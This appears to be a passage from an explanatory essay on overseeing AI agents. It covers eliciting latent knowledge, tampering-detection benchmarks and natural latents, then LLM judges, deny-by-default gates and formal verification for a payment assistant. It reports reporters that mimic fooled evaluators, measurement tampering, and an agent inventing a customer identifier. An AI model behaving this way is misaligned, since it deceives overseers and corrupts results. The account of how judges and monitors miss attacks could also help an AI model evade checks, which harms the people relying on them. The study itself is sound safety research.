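At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the variables that represent the diamond's location and translates them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both give the same answers. They differ when a person would be fooled. If the training labels contain mistakes made by people who were fooled, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

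The payment company would face this choice if it trained a reporter to report whether an account belongs to the named payee. Its investigators would mislabel the cases where a forgery had fooled them, so a reporter that predicted their beliefs would fit the labels best. A direct translator could help only if the assistant's model contained information about whether the account belongs to the payee, and the thief's email does not provide it.

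#### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues considered ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Such labels penalise a reporter that predicts what a casual observer would believe, but not one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. AI assistants could then help people learn more about the world. But training might discover some useful regularities with far less computation than human-style science would need, so people's understanding would still lag behind the predictor's model.

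People could also adopt whichever model predicts best. In the worst case, that model might contain no variable for a diamond or a robber, so people could not use it to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching such a model to human concepts *ontology identification*. They were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining ELK problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also looked for an internal feature of the human simulator that training could penalise. Its *ELK prize results* page adds the idea of rewarding reporters for more varied answers.

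| Training favours | Why this might select the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reporters | The human simulator needs an entire human model | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Fast reporters | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may take less time than reading a very large predictor |
| Reporters that use variables computed early | The predictor represents the theft before it finishes the video | What people will believe may be settled even before the theft |
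| Reporters with varied answers | Honest answers differ between cases that look the same on video | A reporter can choose at random among answers that fit the video |

These counterexamples are hypothetical, so they do not show that training usually produces a human simulator. ARC rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, because it wants methods that keep working as systems become more capable.

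Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of part of the argument. They represent the environment as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decisions and its training reward. Their example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

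By the theorem, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts how the evaluators would judge its answers can do as well as an honest one. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal state, and it does not establish how likely a dishonest agent is. Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name that a question can use, so the difficulty remains even when the system has a variable for everything people ask about.

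### Detecting false measurements

The Alignment Research Center's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a narrower task. When the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, the task is to tell whether the diamond really stays or someone tampers with the cameras. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test methods for such tasks.

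Each example has a true outcome and several measurements of it. When all the measurements are favourable, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome is also favourable and a *fake positive* if it is not. A small trusted set contains only examples whose measurements are correct, while a larger untrusted set also contains examples whose measurements are wrong. The detection methods receive the measurements but not the true outcomes. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

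| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond object in a list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
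| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features of an edited version | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Test results | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true outcomes. For the diamond dataset, the paper calls the remaining gap small in one place and large in another. The function dataset is the closest to current practice. One of its fake positives is a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

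The best method on the stories and the edited texts looks for evidence of tampering by training a probe on the model's internal state to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. Tampering that fools only some of the measurements makes them disagree, and successful tampering may produce a similar internal state. The method therefore needs examples of failed attempts. On the stories, some methods that relied on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

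Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into the data instead of training an AI to tamper. They used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems can hide tampering or how well current methods can detect it.

More recent work tries to change what the system learns from imperfect labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) include a description of the evaluator in each training example. After training, they ask the model to respond as if to a better evaluator than any in its training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after ordinary training and 21.6% with the new method. However, the method worked in just six of nine runs, which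 differed only in their random starting point.

In another experiment the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. The method raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training. Harris and colleagues describe both experiments as proofs of concept, and neither involves tampering. People can easily check a one-digit sum, so the results don't show that a model would report a fact its evaluators could never check. It might instead learn to predict what a more careful person would believe.

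### Variables that any good model must share

Ontology identification would be easier if different systems tended to use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one model's variable can be recovered from another's.

Suppose a bank's register and the roofer's bank statement are each enough to identify the owner of an account, and nothing else connects the two documents once the owner is fixed. The theorem then implies that any model that fully explains why the two agree must determine who the owner is, whatever its variables are called.

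In general, let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world. A *latent* is a variable in a model that the modeller does not observe directly. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The theorem assumes:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ in Alice's model, and independent given Λᴮ in Bob's. Each latent therefore accounts for everything that connects them.

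Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also has *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ on their own. A latent with both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so each observable must determine her latent.

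Temperature is an approximate natural latent. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, any moderately large portion gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the detailed movements in two well-separated portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone and the two are independent once that quantity is fixed.

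The theorem also has an approximate form. If mediation holds exactly and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Knowing one batch of flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

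This approximation provides little protection against rare tampering. Suppose the diamond is missing in one of every 1,000 cases. Before anyone looks at a camera, there are only 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Cameras that always show the diamond therefore satisfy the approximate redundancy condition with ε = 0.0114, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty. A latent that contains no information about the diamond already meets this bound. To get a useful guarantee, Alice needs observables that reveal a missing diamond even when someone has tampered with the camera.

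The theorem also does not imply that the function from Bob's latent to Alice's is short or easy to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. A developer who knew that the vault's predictor determined the diamond's location would still need to train the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

### Whether advanced systems will share human concepts

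Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts usually converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out most of the things the words might refer to. Researchers have found interpretable structure in neural networks. Engineers have successfully merged separate networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues found that different networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

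Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger from AI to whether advanced systems will use human concepts. By his account, Yudkowsky expects their concepts to be fundamentally alien to human ones, at least where it matters. A faithful translation of a human concept would then be very long in the system's own terms, so training would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth thinks nearly all technical plans for controlling such systems would fail in that case, including plans that read their internal states. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

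In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky replies that he would not be surprised to find distinct concepts of electrons in an AI, because such concepts help to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts of possible actions, and much less for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that never feels effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". He considers human values and the willingness to accept correction heavily reflective.

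If he is right, concepts that checkers already handle well, such as amounts and account numbers, would survive best. Concepts such as "private" or "what the user would have agreed to" would fare worst, and harms often depend on these. But another commenter argued that a system that predicts people well will need variables for what people value, because people act on their values. Such variables would help anyone trying to read them, even if the system's own goals did not involve them.

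Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably direct a system towards any intended goal, even when a translation exists. Wentworth doubted that the disagreement was about this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do so either.

Researchers could gather evidence about shared concepts by measuring how translations change as models become more capable. They would choose a fact they can verify independently, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, and find the simplest map from each model's internal state to that fact. They would then test the map on cases where appearances mislead people. Maps that stay short and accurate in more capable models would support Wentworth's view, while maps that grow longer, or work only where appearances are reliable, would support Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reply also implies that the maps will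 deteriorate sooner for a concept such as consent than for one such as temperature.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may represent human concepts because they have to predict human words. The evidence for convergence would be stronger if a system trained only on physical measurements developed the same variables.

A failed search for a concept can mean that the model lacks it or that the method missed it. Training on true labels can help show which. In the generated stories, GPT-4's answers served as the true outcomes. A model trained on them was nearly perfect, while no method without them came close, so the model could evidently learn the distinction and the other methods missed it. This shows that one language model can learn to agree with another about a story, but it is weak evidence about how either represents the world.

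## Ways to narrow the gap and what each costs

A developer who can't read the missing fact from the assistant's own model can still reduce the harm that gets past a checker. The developer can forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones, have a judge estimate what the observables don't show, write down a model of the world and prove things about it, or revise the rule whenever someone discovers a harm that got past it. All of these work better with richer observables, such as the state of the world, a protected record of who authorised an action, or a second run for comparison.

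### Forbidding more than the harm

Suppose the user opens a separate bank account, puts 500 dollars in it, and gives the assistant access to no other money. If the bank refuses overdrafts, the assistant can't lose more than 500 dollars before the user refills the account, no matter who owns the payee's account or what the emails say. The limit works without detecting fraud, but a thief can still take the 500 dollars.

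A *deny-by-default* checker applies the same idea to single actions. It allows only actions on a pre-approved list, such as paying the landlord the monthly rent, and blocks everything else. When the developer added `book_travel`, this checker would have blocked every booking until someone reviewed the new tool.

Pérez-Acle works out when such a list can do its job. He considers a gatekeeper that reviews programs before they run. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let O be the part of P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It may admit or refuse the rest of P as it likes. The gatekeeper therefore needs a set A of admitted programs such that

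O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A contains every program the gatekeeper must allow and none it must refuse. His admission theorem states that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands if and only if some such A is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a program is in A. The programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a decidable set of this kind, and an algorithm that decides such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, an algorithm that eventually confirms every member of A and never confirms a non-member is enough.

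If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, then O equals P, and A must equal P too. This is impossible for a rule such as "never call `transfer`", because no algorithm can identify every program that obeys it. If O is smaller than P, A can be too. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs by their form, and none of them can do anything forbidden.

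The same reasoning helps when the checker lacks a fact rather than computing power. An invariant can avoid both misses and false blocks only if no harmful payment shares a reading with a harmless one. If it only needs to allow obligatory payments, it is enough that no harmful payment shares a reading with an *obligatory* one. In the invented payment records, a company whose only obligatory payments are to known payees and under the cap can block everything else, including 400 harmless payments, and still meet its obligations. But if the roofer's deposit is obligatory, the invariant cannot allow it and also block the thief's identical transfer.

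#### What a strict list gives up

Some deployed systems already make this trade-off. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small extension programs into an operating-system kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are safe.

He also measured the loss on small models of programs with a fixed number of states, which can be classified exactly. The crudest list admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It never admitted a forbidden model, but the share of permitted models it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For a confidentiality rule, the share admitted by a list that accepts only models that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better lists exist, so these figures show how many permitted models a crude list can reject as programs become more complicated.

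Pérez-Acle points out that the forbidden operation in these results is a specified event, not a harm. The claim that everything on the assistant's list is harmless still depends on linking assumptions, for example that the account number listed for the landlord belongs to the landlord. A short list needs fewer of these assumptions, and people can check them one at a time.

The separate account, like the payment cap, prevents payment of the 600-dollar insurance premium. A strict list also leaves many decisions to the user, who may approve a thief's account, as the roofer's client did.

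### A judge with a certificate

A list of recipients helps little when the assistant has to write to strangers, because the danger is then in what the email reveals. A judge can score each email on how likely it is to contain private information, and the checker can block emails that score at or above a threshold, which the developer has to choose.

Ray uses a method called *conformal risk control*, which can certify an average miss rate without assuming that the judge is any good. In its usual form, the developer collects n examples of real violations and has the judge score them. For each threshold, let k be the number of examples that score below it and would therefore get through. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

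(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ,

where δ is the target miss rate. If no threshold qualifies, the checker blocks everything.

The method assumes that the old and new violations are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally probable. A new violation is then equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 violations are ranked by score, so the chance that it falls among the lowest k + 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 1), ignoring ties. The assumption fails if thieves change their methods after the calibration, or if the examples came from office workers and the assistant now serves doctors. Even when it holds, the certificate applies only to the average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold actually chosen may be worse.

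#### What calibration cost in practice

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attacks. He repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything. At a 10% target, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of the attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the data did not confirm that it met the target.

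The result at 5% reflects the number of examples, not the quality of the judges. Half of 35 attacks is 17 or 18, and even a threshold that misses none of 18 gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. Even a perfect judge would therefore have had to block everything, and any other outcome requires at least 19 examples. At 10%, a single miss among 18 gives 2/19, or 10.5%, so the threshold must be low enough to catch even the attack that the judge rated least suspicious. This helps explain why so many harmless instructions were blocked too.

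An attacker can also alter the text the judge reads. Suppose this raises the chance of a miss by at most η at each step. If the developer calibrated the judge to keep the risk of an unsafe run below δ, Ray's bound for a run of H steps becomes δ + Hη. The false approval claims described earlier raised misses by at least 20 percentage points for most judges. With η = 0.2, the bound exceeds 100% at five steps, so it no longer limits the risk. Calibrating to a stricter target can restore the certificate only if someone first proves that η is below δ/H. Experiments with particular attacks can't prove that, because another attack may work better.

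### How misses add up

A low miss rate protects against one attempt much better than against many. Suppose a judge misses 1% of harmful actions, an attacker causes 100 of them, and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that it blocks all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one gets through with probability 63%. In general, with a miss rate of β and H harmful attempts, the probability is

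1 − (1 − β)^H.

To keep the chance of missing at least one harmful action at 5% over 100 attempts, the judge can miss only about one harmful action in 2,000. Certifying a rate that low by the method above takes at least 1,999 example violations.

The risk is much smaller when harmful proposals are rare. If each of 100 proposals has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the judge misses 1% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one harmful proposal gets through is about 1%. The risk also depends on whether the judge's errors are independent across attempts. A judge that always gives the same text the same score will block an exact repeat of a failed attempt, so the attacker has to reword it.

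A developer can calibrate on whole runs to avoid dividing by H. Each recorded run then counts as one example, and as a miss if any violation in it gets through. Nineteen runs without a miss would be enough for a 5% target, but they must be exchangeable with future runs, including in length.

Adding a second judge, and blocking an action when either one flags it, may reduce missed violations a lot or not at all. If each judge misses 1% of violations, both miss between 0% and 1%, depending on how much their misses overlap. False blocks stay the same or increase. If each judge wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they block between 5% and 10%.

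The separate bank account does not weaken with repetition. After 100 attempts, the assistant still can't spend more than the 500 dollars in it.

### What happens after a block

All these rates are for a fixed set of proposals, but an agent may do something else when blocked. Ray therefore ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two judges as the gate.

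| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls gated | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

Chance could explain the fall from 45 attacks to 30, but not the fall to 4. The second gate reached 4 by blocking most of the agent's calls. If each attack depended on a single call and the agent never tried again, blocking 78% of calls at random would have stopped about 35 of the 45 attacks. The gate's reduction of 41 is only somewhat better, so much of its benefit probably came from how much it blocked. The agent also failed most tasks without any gate, so there were fewer successes for a gate to prevent.

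Ray reran 389 of the tasks in pairs, with and without a gate. The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray treats the newly successful attacks as evidence that blocking changes what an agent does next, though variation between runs could explain some of them.

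He also proves that records from an agent running without a gate cannot show this effect. Imagine two assistants whose first payment is sometimes harmful and whose second is always harmless if the first goes through. Their ungated records are identical, so telling them apart requires a test with the gate in place. After a block, the first assistant always proposes a harmless payment, while the second sometimes proposes a harmful one. If the judge gives every payment the same score, a gate that must prevent all harm has to block once for the first assistant and twice for the second.

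### Why one kind of gate raised task success

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether blocking has to have a downside. Both used versions of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline and a shop, in which a task succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) tested a judge that reviewed each proposed action. The same language model planned, acted and judged, with separate instructions for each role. The model could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections the last proposal went ahead anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a judge. A separate audit checked whether successful runs had also followed the procedures, such as verifying the customer's identity. The table compares runs without a judge with runs in which the judge had the written policy.

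| Model and domain | Success, no judge | Success, with judge | Safe success, no judge | Safe success, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The judge hardly changed overall success and led to very little safe success, while the model processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Yet Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the figure Dantas and colleagues cited in their review. Sah and colleagues conclude that judges can identify violations but agents can't recover after being blocked.

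Their counts suggest another reason. In 93.7% of that model's shop runs, the audit found an identifier that the model had invented or could not trace to an earlier result, so at least 625 runs with a judge must have contained one. If the judge had stopped 94% of all such actions and at least 625 still got through, it would have made about 10,000 rejections, but it made fewer than 3,000 across the whole study. The 94% figure probably covers only some of the violations that the audit counted, and the judge seems to have let most of the invented identifiers pass.

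In one run without a judge, a customer was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. A simple program can do this reliably without interpreting the text.

#### Checks against the database

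*Reason Less, Verify More*, from July, tested fixed checks of roughly this kind. One of its four gates blocks a cancellation unless the airline's database shows that the fare, timing, insurance and flight status make the booking eligible. With gpt-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 new runs. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

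The gates raised success because the airline's software would carry out any well-formed request, including a forbidden cancellation. Carrying out a forbidden request made the database wrong and the task fail, usually without an error message. Blocking the request kept the database correct and gave the agent another chance. In a shop simulation whose tools already refused forbidden requests, similar gates did not raise success, which went from 40 of 64 runs to 37.

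In Sah and colleagues' study, by contrast, most successful runs contained a violation that left the database correct. Preventing such a violation cannot fix a failed task and may stop a successful one. The checks also differed, because cancellation rules depend on facts in the database, while Sah and colleagues' judge had to interpret a conversation. The two studies used different models and benchmark versions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the kind of violation or the kind of check.

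Fixed rules can also be wrong. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution, although none of the 161 calls blocked by the cancellation gate were. The gates were written from the airline's policy and tested on the same 50 tasks, so new tasks might reveal more errors. Some of the improvement may also have come from the explanation given with each rejection.

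### Writing down the link to harm

The cancellation gate works because the database is the part of the world that matters in the benchmark. For the roofer's client it is not, and the argument from the rule to the harm may exist only in a developer's head. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose turning that argument into mathematics. Their scheme has three parts:

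- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in the model's terms;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

This world model belongs to the verifier and is separate from whatever the AI system uses to represent the world. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without such a model, a proof can relate inputs only to outputs, but people often want it to relate inputs to outcomes.

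Suppose the payment checker requires the bank to confirm the name on any account number that arrives by email. The world model contains two claims: at most one such email in 50 comes from a thief, and the bank wrongly confirms at most one thief's account in 100, whatever the thief does. The specification allows at most one request in 1,000 to end in a payment to a thief. The verifier multiplies the two limits and gets one in 5,000, so the system passes. The verifier does this calculation before deployment, and the checker only has to read the bank's answer.

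#### Whether the difficulty only moves

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because the developer must now show that the model matches reality. He supports formal proof as one method among several, but would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson raises similar objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, quotes his argument that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had proved that the onboard program was free of certain faults, but not that the spacecraft would land or that a transistor wouldn't fail. He adds that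 a useful model would need detailed data about the initial state of the world.

According to the reply, the guarantees are about a model, but the model can be true without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature peaks at 20 or 49. A model made of such claims is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. It therefore doesn't need complete starting data. In the payment example, an error rate of "at most one in 100" is true if the bank's real rate is one in 300.

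This kind of caution brings back false blocks. A model that allows more is more likely to be true, but a verifier can prove less from it. If the model allows a thief to obtain any confirmation he wants, the verifier can't show that any emailed account is safe, so the checker has to refuse them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 37%, by the same arithmetic as for the judge that misses 1%. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs a very reliable model.

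The reply also recommends monitoring the system and switching to a more cautious controller when the data depart from the model. The verifier then only has to prove that the cautious controller could still recover over the next few steps. This suits a machine that can slow down or stop, but it helps less with a bank transfer, where the first sign of an error may be the roofer calling to say the money never arrived.

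Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current proof methods. That rules out a proof about the model's internal workings, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to check each output without explaining the model. In their view, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might still be unable to obtain such a model in a form they can audit.

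Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof establishes no facts about banks or thieves. Still, a written assumption is easier to test than one nobody has noticed. A reviewer who reads "the bank wrongly confirms at most one thief's account in 100" can ask the bank for its records. The specification of Ariane 5's measuring units stated no such assumption.

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies parts of the scheme to AI agents. Ray lists several such guardrails, including one that uses probabilistic model checking and one that generates verified code. By his account, each fixes a policy language and a checker, then measures how often violations occur. Those rates measure how well agents follow the written policy, but not whether the policy and the model match the world, which is the point in dispute.

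### Revising the rule

A developer can also start with an imperfect rule and improve it as people discover what it misses. AutoSpec (June 2026) turns those misses into new predicates.

In the invented payment records, a checker that blocked every new payee blocked 320 harmless payments and missed two harmful ones, both over the cap and to known payees. Suppose investigators find that the payee's contact details had changed in the previous week in both of those cases, but in only five of the 80 harmless payments over the cap to known payees. If the checker also blocks payments over the cap that follow such a change, it catches all 100 harmful payments and blocks 325 harmless ones. Without this information, the best rule that caught every harmful payment blocked 400 harmless ones.

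Two examples are weak evidence for a new predicate. If an irrelevant fact is true of one payment in ten, it will be true of both missed payments one time in 100. A program that tries 200 such facts will find, on average, two that fit both misses by chance. The developer should therefore test the new rule on harmful payments that were not used to write it, though these may be hard to find if harms are rare.

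The process also depends on someone discovering the harm, so a leak that nobody reports never leads to a revision. A rule added next month does not help the user who already lost her deposit. Agents and thieves can also adapt to each new version. After the check on contact details is added, a thief who controls a known payee's mailbox may wait eight days before asking for money.

#### What is lost when the rule changes

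Each version of the rule can still be a small program that always treats the same trace the same way. But the guarantee now depends on the process that produces the versions. An attacker who can't bypass the checker may try to influence that process, for example by reporting many harmless payments as fraud until the company drops an inconvenient check. The people or programs that approve revisions therefore need the same protection as the checker.

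Evidence about an older version may not apply to a new one. A proof about one program doesn't automatically hold for its replacement, and the developer may have to recalibrate a judge after the agent adapts.

If a revision only removes readings from the allowed set, the new invariant still covers every harm that the old one covered, under the same linking assumptions. The developer can therefore approve stricter versions quickly and require a new safety argument only for versions that allow more. But a rule that only becomes stricter accumulates false blocks. For example, the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases and needed loosening.

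The table compares the approaches for the email and payment assistant.

| Approach | What people must trust | What it misses | What it blocks needlessly | Whether the checker stays simple and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default and limit reach | The approved list, the bank's limits, and the absence of other ways to act | Harm within the limits or through an approved recipient | Useful actions that nobody listed, such as an urgent premium above the limit | Yes |
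| Add a judge | The judge, the example labels, and the similarity of future violations to past ones | A share of harmful actions, which adds up over many attempts | Often a large share of harmless actions when the miss target is strict | The threshold can stay fixed, but the judge is complex and nobody can prove its answers correct |
| Model the world and verify | The world model, the specification and the verifier | Harm that the model or specification leaves out | Harmless actions that a cautious model can't show to be safe | It can, if the verification happens before deployment |
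| Revise the invariant | The people or programs that find misses and approve changes | New kinds of harm until someone discovers them | More with each stricter version, unless someone also loosens the rule | Each version can be simple, but the rule is no longer fixed |
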